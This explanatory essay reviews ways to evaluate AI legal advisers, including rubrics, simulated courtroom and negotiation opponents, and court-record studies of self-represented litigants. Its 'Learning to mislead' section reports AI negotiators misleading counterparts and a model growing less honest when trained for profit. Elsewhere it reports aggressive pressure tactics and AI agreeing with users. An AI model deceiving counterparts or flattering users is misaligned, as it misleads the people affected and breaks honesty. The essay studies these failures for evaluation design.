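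One of DLawBench's US cases comes from *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), in which a mother sued her town because the police had not enforced a restraining order after her husband took their three daughters. A federal appeals court let her claim proceed, but the Supreme Court held that she had no constitutionally protected interest in enforcement. DLawBench marks her theory as mistaken, although a careful adviser had good reason to take it seriously before that ruling. A model tested today may have an advantage over that adviser, because the opinion is famous and may have been in its training data.

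DLawBench also limits the adviser to questioning the client and writing the memo, with no way to inspect a document, look up a case or file anything. The test ends with the memo, so the factory never responds to the worker's claim, and the employer never points out that no policy promised the bonus.

Other researchers have started to connect the client interview with the later stages of a case. *LegalWorld* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese civil cases from the first consultation through drafting, trial and appeal. The simulated clients vary in how well they understand the law and how willingly they disclose facts. What the adviser learns or misses carries over to the later stages, where a second AI lawyer argues for the other side.

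## The case for playing against a simulated opponent

Maria's letter was dangerous because the collector could now use it to argue in court that she had revived the debt. If the collector had banked the $50 and thrown the letter away, she would have lost nothing else. Supporters of simulated opponents think the effect of most steps in a lawsuit depends on how the other side responds, so they want to test the adviser against an opponent that is trying to win. Both sides keep making moves until the case settles or a judge decides it, and the adviser is scored on what the client ends up with.

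With a simulated opponent, the rubric writer does not have to predict every reply. The opponent responds to what the adviser actually did, sometimes in ways no expert foresaw. The simulation also shows the consequences of inaction. If a plaintiff lets a Rule 68 offer lapse, the simulated case goes on to a verdict, and a low verdict costs her money. An adviser who finds an unexpected loophole gets credit if it works.

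An evaluator can also replay the same case, which no real litigant can do. She could save the caterer's case just before the motion, play it to the end many times with and without the motion, and compare the average results. The difference is a direct estimate of the $9,000 loss. This works even if nobody spots the partner's email in advance, as long as the simulated hotel reads the evidence it receives.

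One run of each choice would prove little. On the earlier figures, filing leaves the caterer with $95,000 one time in ten and $35,000 otherwise. Even the average of 16 runs therefore has a standard error of $4,500, so a loss of $9,000 would be barely detectable. Repeated runs also take a lot of computation. Zuo and colleagues report that one complete run of their LegalWorld simulator uses about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write, so 16 runs of each choice would take 16 million tokens to judge one motion.

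Some steps can be tested without an opponent. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in sealed auctions where the best bid is exactly what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever anyone else does. One model bid that amount in every trial and the other in 3.3% of trials. A grader could mark those bids without seeing the rival ones. A rubric can also easily check for the Oregon manufacturer's jurisdiction objection, which adds a few paragraphs to a motion the company is filing anyway and is worth including whatever the plaintiff replies. An opponent is more useful for testing decisions about whether to file, what to reveal and how much to accept.

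### How LegalSim works

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) treats US procedure as a game and searches for strategies that are lawful but harmful. A simulated plaintiff and defendant take turns choosing from 13 moves, which include asking for documents, filing or answering a motion, asking the judge to punish the other side, offering to settle, withdrawing and doing nothing. The program tracks each side's budget, fees and "burden", along with a number for the strength of its case. The players see a list of 13 numbers instead of contracts and emails.

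A rules file sets the cost of each move. A move can also raise a "gate" that blocks certain other moves for a while. Under the bankruptcy rules, for instance, a bankruptcy filing blocks motions and discovery for 60 turns. Badhe also wrote rules for patent, tax, immigration and corporate disputes, but the main results use the bankruptcy rules.

All the gates Badhe describes are temporary. The Oregon manufacturer permanently lost its defence, so LegalSim would need permanent gates to represent that mistake. Adding them should be fairly easy, since the rules are in separate files that a designer can edit.

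The judge is mostly a set of probabilities. A permissive judge has a grant rate of 0.65 and a sanction tendency of 0.25, while a strict judge has a grant rate of 0.35 and a sanction tendency of 0.70.

Badhe compared four kinds of player. The first follows fixed, hand-written rules. The second is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which reads the numbers and picks a move. The third, a hybrid, uses a simple learning program called a contextual bandit to choose a general tactic, such as delay, then asks GPT-4o for a move that fits it. The fourth is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns over many games to favor moves that earned it a reward. It trained for 300 games, all against the fixed-rules player.

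The network earned 0.20 points for each unit of burden it added to the opponent and lost 0.01 points for each unit of its own cost or burden, with a bonus or penalty of 5 points when the case ended. Those weights should alarm a real client, because the network could raise its score by spending 19 units of the client's money to add one unit to the opponent's burden, and adding 25 units of burden earned as many points as the bonus for winning.

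Badhe also gave each player an "exploit score" for how hard it pressed the other side. The ratio of the opponent's fees to the player's own makes up 35% of the score, and a similar ratio for burden makes up 25%. Settlement offers made with a weak case make up another 25%, and a penalty for the player's own sanctions makes up the rest. Badhe flags any game that scores 0.6 or more. That threshold is low, because if two sides spend equally and burden each other heavily and equally, the ratios alone bring the score almost to 0.6. An ordinary hard-fought case can therefore be flagged. In the main results, at least 95% of every player's games were flagged.

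### More pressure, fewer wins

The win rates below count a settlement as half a win.

| Player | Win rate | Exploit score as plaintiff | Exploit score as defendant | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 74.2% | 1.3 | 0.8 | −97.6 |
| Bandit with GPT-4o | 57.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.3% | 15.8 | 5.5 | 95.9 |
| Fixed rules | 25.4% | 40.0 | 8.3 | −97.9 |

GPT-4o's exploit scores were about ten times the trained network's, yet it won far less often. The fixed-rules player had the highest exploit scores and won least often. If real cases work like this, an AI adviser could look formidable while losing, because a client who sees a steady stream of demands and motions may well think that someone is fighting hard for her.

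This result calls for caution for several reasons. GPT-4o's prompt described it as an "adversarial litigation strategy assistant" and included delaying moves among the examples of good play, which probably explains some of its aggression. The exploit score is also a poor measure of pressure because it divides the opponent's fees by the player's own, so a player that spends almost nothing can score very high even if its opponent's fees are low. Scores also varied so widely between games that a few extreme games may account for much of the average.

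The main harmful pattern Badhe reports is nevertheless plausible. A player repeatedly made demands that were costly to answer but small enough to avoid a penalty, with settlement offers in between. A checker who looked at one demand at a time would have found nothing wrong.

### Problems with LegalSim's figures

The ratings in the table's last column come from a standard method that estimates each player's strength from who beats whom. The trained network has the highest win rate, but its rating is almost the same as the fixed-rules player's. The bandit's rating is nearly 200 points higher than the network's, which by Badhe's formula means that the bandit would practically never lose to the network.

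Badhe's explanation is that a player can earn a good rating by keeping its losses close. But the rating formula uses only the chance that one player beats another, so the margin of a loss shouldn't matter.

The network's 74% win rate is also hard to reconcile with its results against individual opponents. Badhe reports that the network had the advantage only over the fixed-rules player, and that the bandit won at least 56% of the time against every opponent. So the network won at most 44% of its games against the bandit and less than half against GPT-4o. Even if it beat the fixed-rules player every time, its average across the three would be below 65%. Perhaps the 74% includes more games against the opponent it had trained on, in which case the network mainly learned to beat one weak player.

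The results on sanctions have a similar problem. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably lower exploit scores, but the data show no effect. The average score was 24.6 at the lowest sanction setting and 25.7 at the highest, and it stayed between 24 and 26 throughout, with margins of error of about eight points either way.

Badhe acknowledges that the findings are not grounded in real judicial data or case law. LegalSim is a useful example of how to build an adversarial test, but its results provide very little evidence about how AI lawyers would behave in court.

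### What courtroom simulators score

Researchers in China have built simulators in which AI lawyers argue before an AI judge. In *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025), AI lawyers argued 1,000 simulated civil cases against each other and stored what they learned. They then scored 12.1% higher on a set of legal questions than they had before. Professional lawyers also rated them on mental agility, legal knowledge and logic. An earlier version, *AgentCourt* (2024), defines agility partly as understanding and answering the opponent's arguments. These are the qualities of a good advocate, but a lawyer could have all of them and still take to trial a case that the client should have settled.

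In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SimCourt, a simulator of Chinese criminal trials, against real cases. Its prison sentences fell in the correct legal range in 88% of 200 cases, against 87% when the model skipped the simulated trial. Simulating the trial helped much more with probation, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 73%. Three legal experts also compared 20 simulated trials with transcripts of the real ones, and preferred the simulated defence lawyer's overall performance every time. The simulated prosecutor did worst on lawful questioning, partly because it asked leading questions.

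Neither measure captures what a defendant usually wants, which is a lighter sentence. In one firearm case, the prosecutor recommended ten months in prison. The real defence lawyer accepted the recommendation and asked for probation, while the simulated lawyer argued for no more than six months, with probation as a possibility. Zhang and colleagues consider the simulated argument better, and it was certainly more thorough. But agreeing with the prosecutor may have been the surer way to get probation, and the experts' 30 criteria did not cover which defence would have helped the client more.

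J1-ENVS doesn't measure client benefit in court either, because the model under test plays the judge in the courtroom scenes. In *Ready Jurist One*, GPT-4o followed civil procedure well, scoring 87.0 out of 100, but it scored only 28.5 for the quality of its judgments.

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulator of Chinese civil trials. It scores the final judgment by how closely it resembles the real one, giving the most weight to the result and the sums awarded. Across 100 cases, holding a simulated trial raised the average score from 5.11 to 5.19 in the main setup, and by about 0.35 points when either of two other AI models was the judge.

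A score like this can penalise good advocacy. On a 30-case subset, Chen and colleagues strengthened the instructions for one side at a time. A stronger plaintiff raised the score from 5.47 to 5.82, which they attribute to clearer claims, but a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. If the defendant's better arguments won a more favourable result, the simulated judgment would move away from the real one and the score would fall.

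LegalWorld comes closest to following a client's interests through a whole case. Zuo and colleagues had 217 people with legal backgrounds rate the simulations, and the average scores for realistic procedure and consistent roles were both almost 9 out of 10. No AI model was best at all three tasks of interviewing, drafting and courtroom argument. But whether there is an appeal in the simulation depends on what happened in the real case, so an adviser can't show good judgment by telling a client to accept a defeat.

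*LawThinker* (2026) argues more broadly that legal simulators often aim for plausible dialogue without checking the reasoning behind it. Realistic dialogue is especially weak evidence of strategic competence, because an exchange can sound like a real lawsuit while the client loses money at every step.

### Bargaining against a calculated benchmark

Most cases settle, and bargaining is easier to score than a trial because economists can sometimes calculate what good play would achieve. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had AI models negotiate a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The two sides took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The benchmark was an equilibrium in which each side does as well as it can against the other and draws sensible conclusions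 from the other's offers.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the main set, where each model negotiated with itself, the models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint profit. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark. After Liang and Xu deducted a cost for each round of delay, the models kept only 66.2% of the possible profit, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. The size of that loss depends on the cost the experimenters assigned to delay. In a lawsuit, that cost could be very high if the talks run on into discovery.

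The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse such deals. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. The equivalent mistake in a lawsuit is to accept a settlement worth less than going to trial. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. A similar check in a legal adviser could easily stop the caterer from accepting less than $30,000.

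The difficult part is arriving at the $30,000 figure. Liang and Xu gave the models the profit formulas, the possible levels of demand and the cost of delay. The caterer's adviser would have to estimate her chance of winning from a contract, some emails and whatever she remembered to mention. A model that bargains almost perfectly when given the figures could still give her terrible advice if its estimate is wrong.

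The models' split of the profit depended heavily on which company had made them. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the top models from different companies faced each other, swapping which one was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Alibaba's top model was highly capable but got only 27% as a seller against the others. An evaluator who tested an agent against only one opponent could therefore mistake a lucky pairing for skill.

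Patience mattered even more. The experimenters told each side how patient to be, and those instructions explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. Each side in this game knew how patient the other was, whereas a plaintiff who urgently needs money would want her adviser to hide her urgency from the defendant.

### When knowing more didn't help

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied what AI bargainers do with private information. A buyer and a seller haggled over groceries and other cheap goods for up to six rounds. Each had a private price limit, and the buyer's was always higher, so a deal was possible. In each round, both sides simultaneously named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

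The benchmark was an even split of the difference between the two limits, which is a common reference point for a fair deal but not the calculated best strategy for this game. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each played both sides, and almost every game ended in a deal.

Sometimes one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. For all five models, the better-informed side got less, although economic theory generally predicts that it will get more. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the buyer, took about 70% of the gain when only the seller knew both limits.

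The offers help to explain why. In about two-thirds of games, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other's limit, then gave ground but still finished ahead. The informed side opened with milder offers and conceded more, perhaps because knowing that a deal was available made it keen to close one.

This could matter after discovery. If the caterer learns from the hotel's files that it would pay up to $70,000, she should be able to get a better settlement, but an AI negotiator might waste the advantage. In the game, though, not knowing the other side's limit was unusually safe, because a deal was always possible and a greedy opening offer could be corrected in the next round without penalty. In a real lawsuit, a plaintiff who opens far too high may offend the defendant or end up at trial.

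### Learning to mislead

The informed models also tried to mislead the other side. In one game, a seller who could accept as little as $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a "fair price". An AI judge rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, and the informed models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Two AI judges disagreed about what counted as lying and what was merely misleading, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

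Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible for itself, using a reward that did not involve deception. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain when it was the better-informed side, and training it as a seller moved the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. The model became less honest in both roles. In one version, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so that buyer lost money on average.

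After one model was trained to play both buyer and seller against itself, the results favoured the seller and fewer deals closed. This reduced the two sides' combined gain by up to 14% of what was available.

The trained buyer seems to have gained mainly through its messages. When the researchers removed them, its price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller relied on aggressive offers instead. Without messages, it kept its price advantage but made far fewer deals.

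A test that scores only the client's money can reward lying, which is a serious problem, especially if a developer later uses the test for training. Real lawyers have duties to the court and the other side, and a lie told in negotiations may come out in discovery or ruin a lawyer's reputation. A bargaining game that ends with the sale has none of those consequences, so the designer has to add them, either by letting the opponent check claims against documents and punish false ones or by failing any adviser who lies.

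### Settlement terms other than money

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had people bargain with each other and used AI as a neutral go-between. They paired up 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, after a pair agreed on terms, GPT-4.1 privately interviewed each person about what they really wanted and then proposed a replacement deal. The new deal took effect only if both accepted it.

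Of the 75 pairs that received a proposal, 65 accepted it. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who had no go-between. The AI changed the price in only two of the 75 proposals. It mostly added terms that people had seldom included, such as when and how to pay, who would handle the transfer and what the seller would guarantee.

The experiment has no calculated optimum, so it can't show how much value the new deals created. The comparison group also had no interview, and some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed or from hearing that the offer was good for both sides.

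A test of settlement advice should probably allow terms other than a sum of money. A hotel that can't pay the caterer $50,000 today might offer her $40,000 and a contract for next year's weddings. A simulator that only allows offers of money would count that as a worse deal, even if she preferred it. A neutral go-between looking for such terms can safely ask both sides for their secrets after they have fixed the price. An adviser who works for one side has the harder task of deciding what to reveal before then.

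### Weak opponents

A poorly simulated opponent makes bad advice look good. If the simulated hotel panics and pays $70,000 whenever a motion arrives, the adviser who files every possible motion will get the best result.

Using the same AI model on both sides creates a less obvious version of this problem, because both players have the same gaps in knowledge. If the model advising Maria lacks the knowledge that a payment can revive an old debt, so does the copy playing the collector. The collector would never use the letter against her, and the test would record no harm.

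Supporters reply that an evaluator can use several opponents of different strengths, made by different companies, and report the results against each. The large swings between companies in Liang and Xu's experiment are a good reason to do this. For well-known traps, the opponent doesn't need to be clever. The collector only has to know that a part payment may restart the clock, and the Florida factory only has to point out that the Oregon company left jurisdiction out of its first motion. A lawyer could write those replies into the program. This would take some of the same work as writing a rubric, but she would need to foresee only the damaging reply, not everything the adviser might do.

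Settlement talks are harder to script because the result depends on how much the other side will give up. Testing an agent against weak opponents in these talks mostly measures whether it can beat weak opponents.

### Invented judges

The caterer's motion is worth filing only if its chance of success is above 25%, and the earlier estimate was 10%. If an evaluator instead used the grant rates chosen by LegalSim's designer, this self-defeating motion would look worthwhile. Even the strict judge's 35% rate would put the value of filing at $56,000, which is $6,000 more than settling, and the permissive judge's rate would put it at $74,000.

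An AI judge that reads the arguments should do better than a fixed probability, but its rulings depend on how the designer sets it up. When Chen and colleagues told the judge in their civil simulator to be impatient, the score for resemblance to real judgments fell from 5.47 to 4.66. Changing only the order of the evidence lowered it to 5.09. Real judges vary too, and a good litigator takes that into account, but nobody knows whether an AI judge varies in the same way.

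One reply is to take grant rates from court records where they exist and repeat the test with a range of judges. An evaluator could then fail only advice that loses money with every plausible judge. She could also check the simulated judge against real decisions before using it. The scores from SimCourt and the civil simulator are useful for this check because resemblance to a real judgment is a sensible measure of a judge, even though it's a poor measure of an adviser who is trying to change the result.

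This check is incomplete in a way that is difficult to fix. Court records show how judges ruled on the motions people filed, but the test requires estimates of how they would have ruled on motions people didn't file. Lawyers tend to file motions they expect to win, so the success rate in the records may be too high for a motion that a careful lawyer would not have filed.

### Overfitting to the simulator

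An agent trained in a simulator may overfit, which means it learns the simulator's quirks instead of strategy. A legal agent might learn that the simulated judge favors long briefs, or that the simulated hotel always accepts the agent's third offer. LegalSim's trained network is a likely example of overfitting, since it rated poorly after training against a single opponent.

The usual defence is to keep some of the test hidden. A developer could train on some opponents, judges and rules, and an independent evaluator could test on others. LegalSim's separate rule files would let an evaluator train an agent on bankruptcy disputes and test it on patent disputes. If the agent's advantage disappears, it probably learned how to win in the bankruptcy simulation rather than a general strategic skill.

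Hidden tests protect less well against bad habits that work almost everywhere. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their bargainers on cheap goods and then tried them on products in three higher price ranges. The trained agents still shifted prices in the same direction and were still less honest. An evaluator who looked only at profits would have concluded that the training generalised well.

Hidden opponents can also share faults if they are all AI models. The simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested were easier to deal with than real people, and a simulated hotel might be too. An evaluator could check by having experienced litigators play the hotel in a sample of cases and seeing whether the same advisers still do best.

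## The case for measuring what happens to real litigants

A litigator who plays the hotel in a test has none of the hotel's money at stake, and an evaluator can't ask a real judge to rule on the caterer's motion a hundred times. Supporters of the fourth view would rather skip simulations and find out whether people who used an AI adviser kept their homes, how much they paid and how long their cases took.

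The other tests all depend on somebody's assumptions. Rubric writers can reward only what they thought of, and the designer of a simulation decides how much the client reveals and how often the judge grants a motion. Measuring outcomes in real cases avoids these assumptions. It also captures things the other tests leave out, such as a client who reads half the advice, misses her hearing, or would have done just as well with the court's free leaflet. If people like Maria end up paying debt collectors more after they use an adviser, it hasn't helped them, even if it scores well on rubrics.

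So far, researchers have mostly looked for AI's effects in court records, and the early results are discouraging.

### More lawsuits, but not more wins

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared about 2.8 million federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions, from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

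Cohen-Sasson then analysed 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. They came from the two large categories where self-representation had grown most, civil rights and a mixed group of claims under other federal statutes.

Courts don't record whether a plaintiff used AI, so Cohen-Sasson looked for three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and certain words that AI models overuse. The method ranks each complaint on all three and flags it if the average rank is above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the relevant measure is the growth in the flagged share since then, which was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely.

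Other plaintiffs fill in a court's standard form, and Cohen-Sasson uses these form complaints as a partial control. The printed wording dilutes any AI prose, so if the method detects AI, flags should rise less on forms. They rose by only 4.3 points. A change in how everybody writes, or in how courts scan documents, would probably have affected both kinds of complaint more evenly. The control is only partial because people can also use AI to fill in a form. It tests the detector, so it can't show whether AI changed the result of anyone's case.

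The table compares freely written complaints from after ChatGPT's release. The last three rows cover only cases that have ended.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where the court clearly gave judgment for one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

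The flagged complaints look more like a lawyer's work but did worse. The difference in wins, about three in 47 cases compared with 28 in 333, could easily be chance. The difference in dismissals is harder to attribute to chance, but timing may explain part of it. Flags became more common as AI use spread, so the flagged cases are newer on average. Among new cases, only the quick ones have ended, and a case that ends quickly for a self-represented plaintiff usually ends in dismissal. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending and that this could distort the results.

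Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, avoid this problem by looking at the same period for every case, the first 180 days after filing. They leave out cases filed too recently to have had 180 days. Their data cover more than 4.5 million federal cases since 2005, again without prisoners, and 46 million entries from court dockets. A docket is the court's running list of everything the parties file and the judge orders in a case.

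The number of cases with a self-represented party averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Self-represented plaintiffs account for the increase. The number of cases in which only the defendant was self-represented, as Maria would be, fell slightly.

Self-represented cases also averaged more docket entries in their first 180 days, rising from 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Together with the larger number of cases, this raised the total number of these entries per court by 158%. Entries also increased in cases with lawyers on both sides, but by less.

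This activity made little difference to how long cases lasted or how they ended. About the same share finished within 180 days as before the pandemic. Among those that did, dismissals rose from roughly 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while losses fell from 19% to 13% and wins stayed below 1%. Shah and Levy describe this as broadly stable. The smaller share of losses could be good for litigants, but only if the extra settlements had decent terms. The outcome figures exclude cases that took longer than 180 days, which may include some of the stronger ones.

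Self-represented litigants could produce this pattern of more activity without better results by taking many self-defeating steps. But docket entries also include judges' orders and the other side's filings, so a busy docket doesn't mean the self-represented party took every step.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If one complaint in seven shows signs of AI, and judges dismiss those complaints 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point, which is too small an increase to notice in Shah and Levy's figures.

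### Did AI cause the increase?

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, later tested this by comparing ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. A new filing fee or a change in how clerks record cases should affect both groups, but chatbots should mostly affect ordinary cases because most prisoners can't use them. By fiscal 2025, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends.

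Prisoners are a poor comparison group because about 90% already represent themselves, which leaves little room for an increase. The differences between types of case are more persuasive. Self-representation rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights suits, where the plaintiff must write her own account of what happened. Small-claims filings in California, which need only a one-page form, did not rise. Zhang and colleagues work for the AI data company micro1, but the court records are public.

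Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts is not convinced by this kind of research. He told the legal news service Law360 Pulse that nobody has shown that AI brings cases to court that would otherwise have stayed out. He added that consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and that filings by self-represented people grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, before AI could have been the reason. The prisoner comparison doesn't rule out an economic cause, because a bad economy mostly affects people outside prison. But it would be odd for a bad economy to cause a larger increase in the cases that need the most writing. AI probably caused much of the increase, although none of these studies can establish how much.

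### Why court records can't show that the advice was bad

Even if AI caused every extra lawsuit, the success rate could fall while the advice helped every plaintiff. Suppose that 1,000 people a year sue without a lawyer, and 40% of them get some money. An AI adviser then makes suing easier, and another 1,000 people with weaker claims join them. Without good advice, only 10% of the newcomers would get anything, but the adviser raises every plaintiff's chances by 5 percentage points. Now 450 of the original group and 150 of the newcomers get money, so the success rate falls from 40% to 30% (600 out of 2,000).

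This is a *selection effect*, a difference in results that comes from who is in each group and not from how anyone treated them. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that the labour of writing a complaint and warnings from lawyers used to keep weak cases out of court. AI removes the labour and tends to agree with the user. Levy similarly argues in 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* that the number of possible complaints has hardly changed, but filing them has become much easier.

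Selection doesn't entirely excuse the adviser. If it drafts a complaint for someone with a hopeless claim and she pays $405 to file it, the filing is a self-defeating step. But a dismissal doesn't prove that the claim was hopeless. A one-in-ten chance of winning $20,000 may well be worth $405 and some evenings of work, even though nine out of ten people who take that chance will lose.

People who use AI also differ from people who don't. Research by the British charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab found that one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot to discuss it or to draft a complaint. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports that these users were more likely to be young, male and employed, and more likely to later seek help from an advice charity. If they did better or worse than other litigants, any of those differences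 might be the reason.

Cohen-Sasson's method of detecting AI use probably doesn't mislabel complaints at random. Random errors would mean that the true gap in dismissals is larger than the measured one. But the method picks up people who paste AI text into a complaint and misses those who use AI to find the law and then write in their own words. The second group may well be more careful, so the flagged complaints may show how the least careful users do, which is different from the effect of AI advice.

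Settlements are the largest gap in the records. Federal data include whether a case settled but not for how much, so a caterer who accepts $30,000 looks the same as one who holds out for $50,000. Cohen-Sasson doesn't count settlements or voluntary withdrawals as dismissals, and the win rate covers only cases that reached a judgment. So a plaintiff who accepts a fair offer within a month of filing and drops the case isn't counted as a winner, even though she has done very well.

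Maria's mistake would not show up in this research. She would be a defendant, and a debt collector would normally sue her in a state court. If she lost, the record might show only a $3,000 judgment, not that she once had a complete defence or that an AI model helped her write a letter.

### Cases that AI seems to have helped win

Some litigants credit AI with winning their cases. NBC News reported in 2025 on Lynn White of Long Beach, California, who fell behind on the payments for her mobile home. Marcus's *The new public defender* reports that she couldn't afford a lawyer. After losing a jury trial, she used ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity for her appeal, which overturned her eviction and spared her tens of thousands of dollars in penalties. Tangermann's *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* quotes her as certain that she could never have won the appeal without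 AI.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, asked about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to help sue four universities that had rejected his son. None took the cases, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the cases. Zhong told Law360 Pulse that AI helped them push back when the other side threatened to make them pay its legal fees. Responding to a threat like that takes strategy as well as drafting, because the litigant has to judge whether to give in.

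Law360 Pulse also describes a case that had the opposite outcome. A self-represented plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, which the opposing lawyer, James Tyminski, thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believes a lawyer could have won her something. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate the strength of a claim against his own client, but he has a professional interest in people seeing lawyers as valuable.

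These stories don't show how often AI helps. Reporters are more likely to cover people who win with a chatbot than people who lose, and White can't know how her appeal would have gone if she had stayed with the tenants' group that was helping her. But the stories make it hard to argue that AI advice is useless in court. They also show why averages can mislead, since an adviser might save some clients' cases and ruin others' without changing the overall success rate.

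### What a random offer of help can show

Researchers who study human lawyers have faced the same selection problem for decades. People with strong cases may be more likely to look for a lawyer, and lawyers may pick the cases they expect to win. Comparing litigants who had lawyers with those who didn't will then overstate how much the lawyers helped.

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, solved this by randomly selecting who would be offered representation. They worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represent people who can't afford a lawyer. The cases were appeals over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts, and the bureau had more requests than it could handle. Of the 207 eligible callers who agreed to take part, 78 received an offer of representation from the bureau, and the other 129 received the names of other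 legal services.

Random assignment matters here because some appeals are easier to win than others. Claimants across the state won 47% of the appeals they started themselves and 75% of those their employers started, according to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*. A clinic that took more employer-started appeals would have a higher win rate even if it didn't improve anyone's chances.

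The offers had no statistically significant effect on whether people won, but they delayed the proceedings by about two weeks on average. About a third of the bureau's clients had wrongly been refused benefits and would eventually win, so for many of them an offer of free help probably meant a longer wait for money they needed. Greiner and Pattanayak conclude that, in purely financial terms, the people the bureau reached might have been better off without the offer.

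They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had suspected that an offer of a lawyer could hurt a client in any setting. This finding is the best evidence for measuring real results. The students prepared witnesses, researched the law and questioned people at the hearing, and the bureau was well respected. A rubric for good advocacy would probably have given them high marks and missed the delay.

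The study was small, though. By a rough calculation, it could reliably detect a difference in win rates only of about 20 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that good lawyers might make little difference because the people who called were unusually capable, the hearings were easy to handle without a lawyer, or the issues were simple. Lawyers can matter more elsewhere. Randomised studies in New York City and Massachusetts found that full representation helped tenants facing eviction.

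The study measured the effect of being offered a lawyer, which differs from the effect of having one. Some people turn the offer down, and some who receive no offer find help elsewhere. The same distinction applies to an AI adviser, because people can ignore its advice.

### Do people follow AI's advice?

People often follow advice from AI, at least on personal matters. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. For high-stakes advice, the figure was still above 60%.

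The advice did them no measurable good. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation, and no different at the follow-up. Within the advice group, those who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that the advice worked, because people who followed suggestions about their hobbies reported the same kind of improvement. Cheerful or motivated people may be more likely to act on suggestions. A trial of legal advice should therefore compare everyone who was offered advice, whether or not they followed it, with everyone who wasn't.

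Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports, and signing a settlement is different from changing one's sleeping habits. People also don't accept everything an AI model tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people took moral advice that an AI had justified badly. That reluctance offers little protection against a self-defeating step, which usually comes with a good justification. Maria, for example, received a sensible but incomplete explanation about showing good faith.

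### A trial of AI legal advice

As of December 2026, no randomised trial appears to have reported whether an AI adviser improves people's results in court. The closest work is in Los Angeles, where more than half of tenants in eviction cases failed to file an answer in 2023. Stanford University researchers are testing redesigned notices, text-message reminders and online access to court papers there. They plan to evaluate AI tools next, including one that helps court staff find legal errors before the court enters a default judgment. That tool could protect tenants, but it doesn't advise them.

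The design of the current trial would suit a test of AI advice. In *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, Bernal and Caspi (2026) plan to include 20,000 cases and use the last digit of each case number to decide which notice the case gets. The clerk gives out the numbers in order, so nobody can steer a promising case into a particular group.

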